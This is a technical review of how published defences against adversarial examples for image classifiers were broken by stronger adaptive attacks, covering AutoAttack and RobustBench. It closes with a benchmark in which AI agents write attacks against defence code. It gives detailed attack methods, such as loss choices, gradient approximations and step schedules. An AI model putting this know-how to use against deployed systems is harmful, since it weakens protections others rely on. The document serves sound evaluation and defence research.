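Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 always finds an input, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other input the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. The detector is robust up to ε, so if it accepts that input, it must classify it correctly. The classifier's answer is therefore correct whichever input the search finds.

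Conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 becomes a detector robust up to ε if it rejects every input that has a differently classified point within ε/2. This detector makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than the original classifier, because it also rejects those on which the classifier was not robust.

Both constructions are far too slow to use, since each has to search an entire region for every input. But neither needs new training data, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones. If Tramèr is right, a claim about a detector at distance ε deserves as much suspicion as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2. Someone who reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255 is implicitly claiming a classifier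 with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79% at that limit.

To apply the check, a reader adds up the classifier's ordinary error rate, the detector's false-alarm rate and the share of attacks it misses, then subtracts the total from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, by Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues, this gives 100 − (5 + 20 + 19) = 56% at an L2 distance of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at a distance of 2. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. These are some of the results:

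| Detector | Test and limit | Implied claim | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

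Most of these designers had used only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as claims about the worst case. A failed check often means that nobody had attacked the detector properly. Raghuram and colleagues did run an adaptive attack, but they reported robustness on MNIST up to an L2 distance of 8.9. That exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the original image with a picture of another digit. Their attack must have missed adversarial examples that were easy to construct.

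A claim that passes the check can still be false, as the figure for Roth and colleagues would be if a better attack existed. A claim that fails might be a real breakthrough, though Tramèr points out that the defence's designers should then say so and expect scrutiny. The comparison also needs up-to-date figures for the best classifiers, which are themselves uncertain because they come from attacks too. The proof depends on two steps of ε/2 never leading further than ε. This holds for all the usual norms, but not for attacks that replace a patch of the picture, where the limit is the size of a connected block of pixels.

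## Adaptive tests that were still too weak

The detector by Roth and colleagues passed Tramèr's plausibility check, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) had already reduced its detection rate to zero in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Its designers had claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples and had tried an attack that accounted for the detector's randomness. It was one of thirteen published defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated wholly or partly, most of which had survived an adaptive attack by their own designers.

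### Thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. If two defences rested on the same idea, they took only one. They reported results for every defence they chose, not just the ones that failed. The sample isn't random, so the failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for published defences in general. Carlini noted in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that only three of the papers lacked an adaptive attack. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the new results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

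Percentages in the table are accuracy under attack unless marked otherwise. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031).

| Defence | Main idea | Designers' result | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Keep only the largest values in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd (Roth) | Detect sensitivity to noise | 71.4% detected | 0% detected |
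| Generative classifiers | Model how each class produces pictures | Resisted standard attacks | Attack always succeeds |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compress the picture | MNIST: over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels is enough |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Train with a different loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combine many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
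| Ensemble diversity | Combine networks trained to differ | 48% at L∞ 0.01 | 0% |
| EMPIR | Vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% at L∞ 0.1 | 1.5% at L∞ 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | Compare transcripts of part and all of a recording | Unlimited attack sometimes failed | Always succeeds, with a change of 46 against 41 undefended |
| Mixup inference | Blend the picture with others | about 57% | 43.9% |
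| ME-Net | Delete pixels and rebuild the picture | 35%, or 50% with adversarial training | 15%, or 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train one detector per class | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Check noise and distance to the boundary | Resisted most attacks | 0%, none detected |

### Three of the attacks in detail

Roth and colleagues assumed that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. Their detector adds noise to a picture many times and measures how far the predicted class's lead over each other class falls on average. It rejects the picture if any lead falls too far. Suppose the limit is a fall of 4. An ordinary picture whose lead drops from 10 to 8 would pass. A Carlini–Wagner example with κ = 0 starts with almost no lead, and noise might push it back across the boundary, to a lead of −6. An attack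 that keeps raising the wrong class's score might produce a lead of 40 that drops to 30. The detector would reject both adversarial examples because their leads fall by more than 4.

The designers averaged gradients over the noise, which is the usual remedy for randomness, but their attack still made the lead as large as possible. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary picture of another class and altered the original until its logits matched that picture's, which gave it an ordinary lead. The altered pictures always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught only 10%, because it needs looser thresholds to keep false alarms down. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged gradients over the noise, detection fell to 0%.

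Asymmetrical adversarial training, by Yin and colleagues, looked much stronger, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. In one version, an ordinary classifier assigns the picture a class, then an adversarially trained detector for that class accepts or rejects it. Once the classifier was wrong, Yin and colleagues' attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, but the defence uses only the detector for the assigned class. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a picture "dog", the dog detector scores −1, the truck detector scores 2, and the defence accepts scores above 0. The attack may keep raising the truck score to 4 or 5, improving its loss at every step, while the dog score stays below 0 and the defence keeps rejecting the picture.

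The better attack picks a target class in advance. It makes the classifier predict that class by a small margin, then raises only that class's detector score. Tramèr and colleagues ran it for 100 steps on each wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false-alarm rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In the other version, which has no separate classifier and predicts the class with the highest detector score, a similar change cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps and using ten random starts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. The remaining 37% may therefore be real robustness, though ordinary adversarial training does better.

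The evaluation of ensemble diversity used a suitable loss but stopped the attack too soon. Pang and colleagues had trained several networks together, rewarding them for differing in the probabilities they gave to wrong classes. They tested the ensemble with many attacks, but three of these were nearly identical and ran for only 10 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit. Ten such steps reach the limit only if they all go in the same direction, so the attack has no steps left to correct one that goes the wrong way.

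Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. More steps didn't help, so a tester who relied on convergence alone would have stopped there. Using three random starts per picture lowered accuracy to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily distorted picture the model already gets wrong and moves along the class boundary towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

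### How the faults show in the results

The problem with ensemble diversity was visible in its own results. At a limit of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4% against 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model, which was unlikely for a method without adversarial training. A loss that doesn't match the attack's goal is harder to spot because the optimiser appears to be working. The tester has to plot both loss and attack success, and check whether they rise together.

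An adaptive attack often does little better than an oblivious one when the tester attacks the parts of a defence separately. Mixup inference blends each picture with several random others and averages the logits. Its designers tested it by making several adversarial examples for each picture and averaging the resulting perturbations. Accuracy was about 57%, not far below the 63.4% under an oblivious attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same model without the defence scored 42.5%, so the blending had added almost no robustness.

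The sparse Fourier defence was not originally tested by attacking the whole system. Adversarial examples were made against the bare classifier and then compressed. The claimed accuracy of over 75% with 55 changed pixels was implausible, since changing 25 pixels can be enough to change how a person reads a digit. The compression was fully differentiable, and the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack through it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended model.

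Complicated attacks are hard to debug. Turning a Weakness into a Strength rejects a picture if noise changes the prediction, or if an attack would need too many steps to change it. Its designers tested it with an attack whose loss had four terms, which were unlikely to improve together. In their simpler tests, at an L∞ limit of 0.1, an attack using cross-entropy succeeded 8.5% of the time and one using the logit gap over 32%, though such attacks usually differ by a few percentage points. The gap arose because the code used the raw gradient instead of just its sign, so the tiny gradients of cross-entropy barely moved the picture.

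Tramèr and colleagues instead took a high-confidence adversarial example and searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. There usually was one. In every case, they found that simple attacks were stronger than the designers' complicated ones, partly because a simple attack that fails is easier to diagnose.

The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.5, where accuracy on ten classes cannot exceed 10%. This was a sign that the attack was too weak, but the paper cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. The defence's code took logarithms and exponentials in an order that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and using the logit gap as the attack's loss cut accuracy at a limit of 0.031 from 57% to below 20%. Targeting every wrong class with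 repeated starts cut it to below 5%.

A weak attack also weakens the defence itself if the designers use it for adversarial training, as happened with thermometer encoding. ME-Net probably had the same problem. It kept 32% accuracy when combined with adversarial training, but the same network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone.

No single fix would have strengthened all thirteen evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues group their methods into six themes. The most common, attacking the full defence or something close to it, applied to seven of the thirteen. They advise against using their attacks as templates, because several designers had evaluated their defences poorly by reusing an attack built for another defence.

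### Sabre

In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, found two signs of a faulty test in its published results. On MNIST, Sabre kept over 60% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.5, which is impossible. In another test, it scored 83% on unaltered pictures and 94% under attack. The authors replied that accuracy had risen because Sabre removes noise from its inputs. Carlini pointed out that, in that case, leaving the pictures unaltered would have been a stronger attack than the one they used.

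The cause was a coding error. The evaluation used BPDA, the approximate backward pass described earlier, on a transformation that didn't need it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) removed it by changing one line, which reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The defence's developers said that their first code release had been incomplete and published a version with an extra rounding step. Rounding does need BPDA, but the new code didn't use it for that step. Adding it broke the defence again.

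The authors said the defence needed a further fix. Carlini asked for it six times over six weeks and appealed to the conference's programme chairs, without success. When the new code arrived, it changed about 300 lines, and disabling one of them was enough to break the defence a third time. The authors argued that the added components were not fundamental and that a conference paper has limited space. This is a weak justification for the omission. The paper should have described the rounding step if Sabre needs it to stop the first attack, and otherwise the first attack remains valid.

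### Ensemble everything everywhere

Both sides made errors in the next case. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a classifier that takes noisy copies of a picture at four resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, shifts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes something like the third-highest score for each class. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the model produced changes people could recognise as features of the target class, and took this as further support.

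A re-evaluation of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence in November 2024 reported accuracy near zero. But its attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and the limit of 8/255 applied to each round's change from the previous round's output, not to the total change from the original picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured total changes of 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds, the total could reach 160/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) acknowledged the mistake and corrected it in a new version of their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

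The corrected attack still found a large gap. These are its results on models trained with the released code, for 100 test pictures:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary iterative attack, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
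| More steps, more averaging and the logit gap | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax during the attack caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, which suggests that CrossMax was a main source of masking. A planted-example test of the kind Zimmermann and colleagues devised had already shown that the original evaluation was too weak. Every picture had a planted example, but the evaluation's attack found only 60% of them.

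Fort's own bounded attack left over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, well below the original 48%. That figure was preliminary and came from a larger version of the model, so it doesn't contradict the new results. Fort argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count, because people see the wrong class too. At a lecture, most of the audience chose "road" for an altered picture of a house when given a short list of classes. The demonstration used only two pictures and a restricted choice, which is weak evidence for changing the measure. Zhang and colleagues inspected their own examples and found recognisable changes in only some of them.

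### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Purification uses the same process to clean an input. The defence adds noise to the picture to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. Computing an exact gradient through all those steps takes a lot of memory, so researchers have often used approximations.

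Two early defences of this kind were DiffPure and GDMP. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked both using gradients computed through a shortened version of the cleaning process. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.8% under this attack, compared with 74.4% when the gradients were computed with a numerical method its designers had used. GDMP's accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 75.6% under BPDA.

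Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024) then found errors in the exact-gradient code that earlier attackers had written. Some code used slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes, and none of it accounted for every way the input could affect the result. They also objected to testing each finished adversarial example on a single random purification. When they corrected the gradients, purified each picture ten times and counted any mistake as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 17.2% for DiffPure and 7.0% for GDMP.

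Part of that drop comes from the stricter rule. If each purification has a 10% chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one error in ten is 65%. The rule suits an attacker who can keep resubmitting a picture, such as a spammer, but it exaggerates the risk when the attacker has only one try. If the defence instead takes a majority vote over the ten purifications, accuracy under attack is 39.5% for DiffPure and 16.8% for GDMP. A BPDA attack on the same voting systems would have given 72.3% and 53.5%, so the faulty gradients made a large difference even without the stricter rule.

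The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, a newer defence that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the cleaning. The original test did not compute gradients through this guidance, although the input affects the answer only through it. The reported accuracy on one network was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues found 2.73% when a single misclassification among 128 purifications counted as a failure, and 25.78% under a majority vote.

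BPDA suits JPEG compression, which hardly changes a picture, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion models make larger changes even to clean pictures. In a November 2026 test on web pages read by AI agents, reported in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), an attack using BPDA through JPEG compression cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3%. But *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), published a month earlier, still relies on BPDA against a diffusion defence because full gradients take a lot of computation. That choice is understandable, but the result probably overstates the defence's robustness.

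### The same mistake in privacy research

Researchers have repeated this mistake when testing defences against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs recognisable examples of a model's training data. To attack a face-recognition model, the attacker searches a face generator's outputs for pictures that the model assigns to a chosen person. A separate classifier then checks whether the reconstruction matches that person.

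Most of the recent tests of model inversion defences used one attack with its published settings, even on defences that alter the gradients it depends on. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), Smith, Torp and Breuer changed the attack's loss and raised its learning rate tenfold. On a set of celebrity faces, the share of successful reconstructions rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the defence. It went from 10.5% to 69.2% for the NegLS defence and from 40.1% to 87.3% for Trap-MID.

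The undefended model's leakage also rose, from 82.3% to 96.9%. NegLS therefore still helps, but its advantage shrank from 72 percentage points to 28, and Trap-MID's from 42 to 10. These changes were generic, so attacks designed for each defence might expose more leakage. The judging classifier also affects the result, and a better attack would not have corrected the error it introduced in one test. For one adversarially trained model, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of the same pictures.

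### Who should attack a defence

Designers know their defence best, but they have little to gain from breaking it. Carlini observed in 2020 that someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it usually has nothing to publish. Each major machine-learning conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, too many for the available experts to review. Reviewers also tended to want high accuracy under every threat model. Carlini would rather they accepted sound results under narrower ones, which would give designers less to lose from an honest test.

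A lack of attack techniques is no longer much of an excuse for weak tests. Tramèr and colleagues used only known methods against the thirteen defences, and Zhang and colleagues also relied on known methods four years later. Independent attackers have a better reason to keep trying than a defence's designers do, and Carlini argued in 2024 that hundreds of people were capable of the work. To encourage them, he offered dinner to anyone who broke a defence from a top security conference before he did. Outside attackers have their own bias, since a dramatic break makes a better paper than a failed attack. They also make mistakes, as the first attack on Ensemble everything everywhere shows.

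Published code makes both kinds of error easier to find. The designers of all thirteen defences released their code or supplied it on request, which let Tramèr and colleagues find the missing sign operation and the unstable logarithms. The code also showed which adaptive attack the designers of Mixup inference had run, since their paper described it in two different ways. However, the designers of temporal dependency, the speech defence, did not release their attack code, so Tramèr and colleagues built a working attack but could only guess why the original had failed.

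After their own error, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished adversarial examples to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original pictures and the original defence. That check would have revealed the oversized changes immediately. It works only for successful attacks, because a failed attack leaves no adversarial examples to inspect. When a designer reports that an attack found nothing, an outsider needs the attack code to judge the result.

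## What standard attack suites and automated attackers can settle

Many of the tests described so far failed because of a badly chosen setting, such as too small a step size or a loss that rounded to zero. An attack suite removes those choices by running the same attacks with the same settings on every model. The best-known suite is AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

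### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack looks for adversarial examples within a fixed limit, usually in L∞ or L2.

| Attack | What it searches for | Effort per picture | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong class | 100 steps | The usual gradient attack, without a step size to tune |
| AutoPGD with DLR | Each of nine wrong classes in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps | Works even when the logits are very large |
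| FAB | The smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps | Minimises distance, and can succeed where gradients are partly masked |
| Square Attack | Any wrong class, by random search | 5,000 queries | Needs no gradients |

AutoPGD starts with steps twice as long as the limit. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best picture found so far. The long early steps explore the whole allowed region, and the short later ones refine the result. The designers' own evaluation of the ensemble diversity defence used ten fixed steps of a tenth of the limit, which allowed neither this exploration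 nor the refinement.

The DLR loss divides the gap between the top two logits by a second gap, so the scale of the logits cancels out. For logits of 5, 3 and 0, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the ratio is still 0.4, but the logit gap in the Carlini–Wagner penalty grows from 2 to 200. When Croce and Hein used each loss in the same kinds of gradient attack, the Carlini–Wagner penalty did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on some models and was never more than 5 points better. The targeted version of DLR uses the third- and fourth-highest logits, so it needs at least four classes, and a tester couldn't run the standard suite unchanged on the two-class ballot networks discussed earlier.

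FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat, and steps towards it while keeping the total change small. Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, it measures distance, and AutoAttack counts the attack as successful if the distance is within the limit.

These are some of the accuracies under attack that Croce and Hein reported. The first four models classify CIFAR-10 images, with an L∞ perturbation limit of about 8/255, and the last classifies MNIST digits, with a limit of 0.3.

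| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Controlling neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
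| Adversarial training (MNIST) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

On the first model, any of the gradient attacks would have given roughly the right answer. On the second, cross-entropy hardly worked, because the logits were so large that almost every entry in the gradient was zero. FAB never succeeded against k-winners-take-all, leaving its accuracy at the ordinary 79.28%, but Square Attack did well. DLR was the most dependable. Over the 49 models without randomness, it was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack, while FAB fell as many as 59 points behind, Square Attack 70 and cross-entropy 89.

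Under AutoAttack, 48 of those 49 models had lower accuracy than their designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The remaining model's accuracy was 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack than under an attack that its designers had restarted 180 times.

Croce and Hein also ran a modified suite on six randomised models. They tested three of the models at two limits, which made nine cases. Where the randomness mattered, the suite averaged 20 gradients at each step. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a small random change in the classifier can make them fail. Accuracy under the suite was lower than reported in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven.

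These results made a strong case for the suite in 2020, but the tests it was compared with were often poor. Beating the designers' own attack does not show that an attack is close to the best possible.

### Combining results image by image

A model is robust on an image only if no allowed change to the image fools it, so an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on 1,000 images that a model classifies correctly. One attack succeeds on 380 images and the other on 350, including 300 on which both succeed. The number broken is 380 + 350 − 300 = 430, so robust accuracy on these images is at most 57%. Reporting only the better attack would give 62%, and averaging the two would give 63.5%.

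To calculate this, the tester has to keep the result for every image, because the two success rates don't show how many images fell to both attacks. The combined figure would be 62% if every image broken by the weaker attack had also fallen to the stronger one, and 27% if no image had fallen to both. In the table above, FAB alone left bilateral adversarial training with 31.19% accuracy, and the other three attacks broke a further 1.84% of the test images.

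AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones, which makes its log easy to misread. In a demonstration on the RobustBench project page, a model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. The cross-entropy attack fooled it on 19 of those, and the DLR attack fooled it on one of the remaining 27. The low count doesn't show that DLR is weak, because it wasn't run on the 19 easier images. The model's final robust accuracy is 26 out of 50, or 52%.

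Randomised defences need more careful evaluation, because choosing the best of several attacks on each image also selects runs that succeeded by chance. Croce and Hein ran each attack five times and chose, for each image, the attack that did better on average.

### RobustBench

A fixed attack suite lets researchers compare models trained by different groups. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for which they run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the designers' results. The leaderboard limits L∞ perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

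To be admitted, a defence must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences without these properties usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on them. The rules exclude defences that round pixels, make random choices or search for a clean version of each picture, which rules out many of the broken defences in earlier sections. Anyone who quotes an AutoAttack result for such a defence beside RobustBench scores is relying on a test that its creators don't consider reliable for that kind of defence.

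A stronger attack can replace AutoAttack's result even for an admitted model. Anyone can submit one, and the leaderboard ranks each model by the lowest accuracy that any accepted test has found. AutoAttack also issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which is one of the signs of masking described earlier. The k-winners-take-all defence led to this rule, because its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack ran from 30 starting points instead of one.

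The adapted results change which model ranks first. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. It is an adversarially trained network from 2024 that used 300 million synthetic images. Another entry uses the same network with MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. This entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of about 1.6 points. When testers replaced the operation's gradient with an approximate backward pass, accuracy fell to 73.10%, and the entry now ranks second.

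Two other entries show the same pattern:

| Addition to an existing network | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a network from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a network from 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In the last case, the tester made adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them. All three additions appeared to help under AutoAttack, but all three models ended up less robust than the network they were built on. A small gain from a new component is therefore weak evidence if AutoAttack is the only test, because the component may have slightly hindered the attack without making the model more robust.

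On ImageNet, the best model on the project page in May 2026 had a robust accuracy of 59.68%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a top score of 62.12%, but that is another MeanSparse model's result under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench lists that model's best-known accuracy as 58.92%. Readers who quote a leaderboard score need to check which column it comes from.

Bunzel also found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may be missing recent progress. The scores also don't show how much accuracy on unaltered pictures is lost in making a network robust. On these pictures, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same design.

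For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the scores seem fairly reliable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured 47% for the original CIFAR-10 network in 2018, and AutoAttack lowered this to 44.04%. Many researchers have since tested new attacks on that network. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the best attack on it beat the second best by only 0.03 points, and the second beat the third by 0.04. They warn that attacks may now be overfitted to such a heavily used model, which is one reason they collected so many other models.

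### Dummy classes

A defence can meet all three of RobustBench's conditions, and AutoAttack can still give misleading results on it. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) studies a defence called DUCAT, which gives every real class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has 20 outputs instead of 10. Training teaches the network to classify an ordinary cat as "cat" and an adversarially altered cat as "dummy cat". In use, the defence converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so both answers are correct.

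Suppose the logits for a picture of a cat are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog", with everything else lower. A standard attack alters the picture to raise another logit above the one for "cat". The closest is "dummy cat", and the network has learned to move altered cats towards that class. The attack might end with logits of 3.5, 6 and 3, which meets its objective, but the defence still outputs "cat".

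The standard objective for a picture of true class y is

Z(x′)ᵧ < max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y}.

If d is the dummy partner of y, fooling the defence actually requires

max(Z(x′)ᵧ, Z(x′)_d) < max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y and i ≠ d}.

In the example, "dog" or "dummy dog" has to score higher than both "cat" and "dummy cat". The loss doesn't match this goal, which is the same kind of fault that Tramèr and colleagues found in the test of asymmetrical adversarial training. More steps or restarts do little to correct it.

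The adapted attack works against both logits at once. It uses the rescaled cross-entropy described earlier, which divides the logits by the gap between the top two. Writing L(y) for this loss with respect to class y, the attack maximises

α · L(y) + (1 − α) · L(d), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(Z(x′)ᵧ − Z(x′)_d))).

The weight α shifts the attack towards whichever of the two logits is higher. With c = 2, α is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.88 when the real class leads by 1, and 0.12 when the dummy leads by 1. With a very large c, the attack works on only the higher logit at each step. Yu and colleagues found that this made the attack weaker than a moderate c did, presumably because the other logit can rise again.

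These are the results for DUCAT combined with ordinary adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.81% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 100 steps | 73.03% |
| Rescaled cross-entropy, 100 steps | 65.14% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, 100 steps | 62.71% |
| AutoAttack | 58.61% |
| Adapted attack, 100 steps | 32.01% |
| Adapted attack with targeted runs, 1,000 steps | 29.52% |

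The adapted attack overtook AutoAttack's final result after three steps. The Carlini–Wagner loss did worst, probably because it raises the logit of only the strongest competing class, which here is usually the harmless dummy class. Cross-entropy also raises the other classes' logits to some extent.

A chart at the start of the paper gives different numbers for what it labels the same defence on the same dataset: 71.72% for the Carlini–Wagner loss, 56.80% for AutoAttack, and 35.60% and 26.42% for the two adapted attacks. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Some values are higher and others lower, so a single change, such as a slightly weaker model, wouldn't obviously explain it. In both sets, the figure for the stronger adapted attack is about 30 points below AutoAttack's, so the main finding doesn't depend on which set is right.

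The size of the error varies with the training method. With MART, another form of adversarial training, DUCAT's accuracy fell from 50.18% under AutoAttack to 39.83% under the adapted attack. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the version with ordinary adversarial training fell from 25.20% to 10.55%.

DUCAT had seemed to offer high ordinary accuracy without the usual loss of robustness. RobustBench lists a network of the same general type, ResNet-18, with 85.71% ordinary accuracy and 52.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. DUCAT's ordinary accuracy is about 3 points higher, but its robust accuracy under a suitable attack is about 23 points lower.

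A tester can detect the problem without a new algorithm by saving the altered pictures and checking which of the 20 outputs is highest. If most failed attempts end in the true class's dummy output, the attack has been optimising the wrong objective. The same check is useful for any defence that translates, merges or rejects some of its network's outputs.

### Attacks written by AI agents

To adapt an attack to a defence, someone has to read the defence and work out which objective suits it. A fixed suite can't do this, but an AI agent (a language model that can write and run code) may be able to. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do the whole job. Each agent receives a defence's paper and code, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark then measures the defence's accuracy on those images, so the score depends only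 on whether the attack works.

Carlini and colleagues had difficulty finding defences that still ran. They started with 612,495 papers from the preceding ten years and automatically narrowed them down to 1,652 that might describe a defence. From these they picked 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. For more than three-quarters of the 211, they could not get the code running in a few hours, usually because the software was outdated or instructions were missing. An outsider with only that much time could not have tested those defences. This left 46 papers and 51 implementations.

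They added 24 implementations from a self-study course on evaluating robustness. These are also defences from the research literature, but the course's creators rewrote them to be as simple and clear as possible. Comparing the two sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from working with real research code.

| Agent | Teaching-style defences | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
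| Best agent on real code | 54% | 21% |

The agent that did better on the exercises did worse on real code, so a test that used only tidy examples would have ranked the agents in the wrong order. A model might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but this probably didn't inflate the results much. When Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the paper describing the successful attack, the agent's success rate did not improve significantly.

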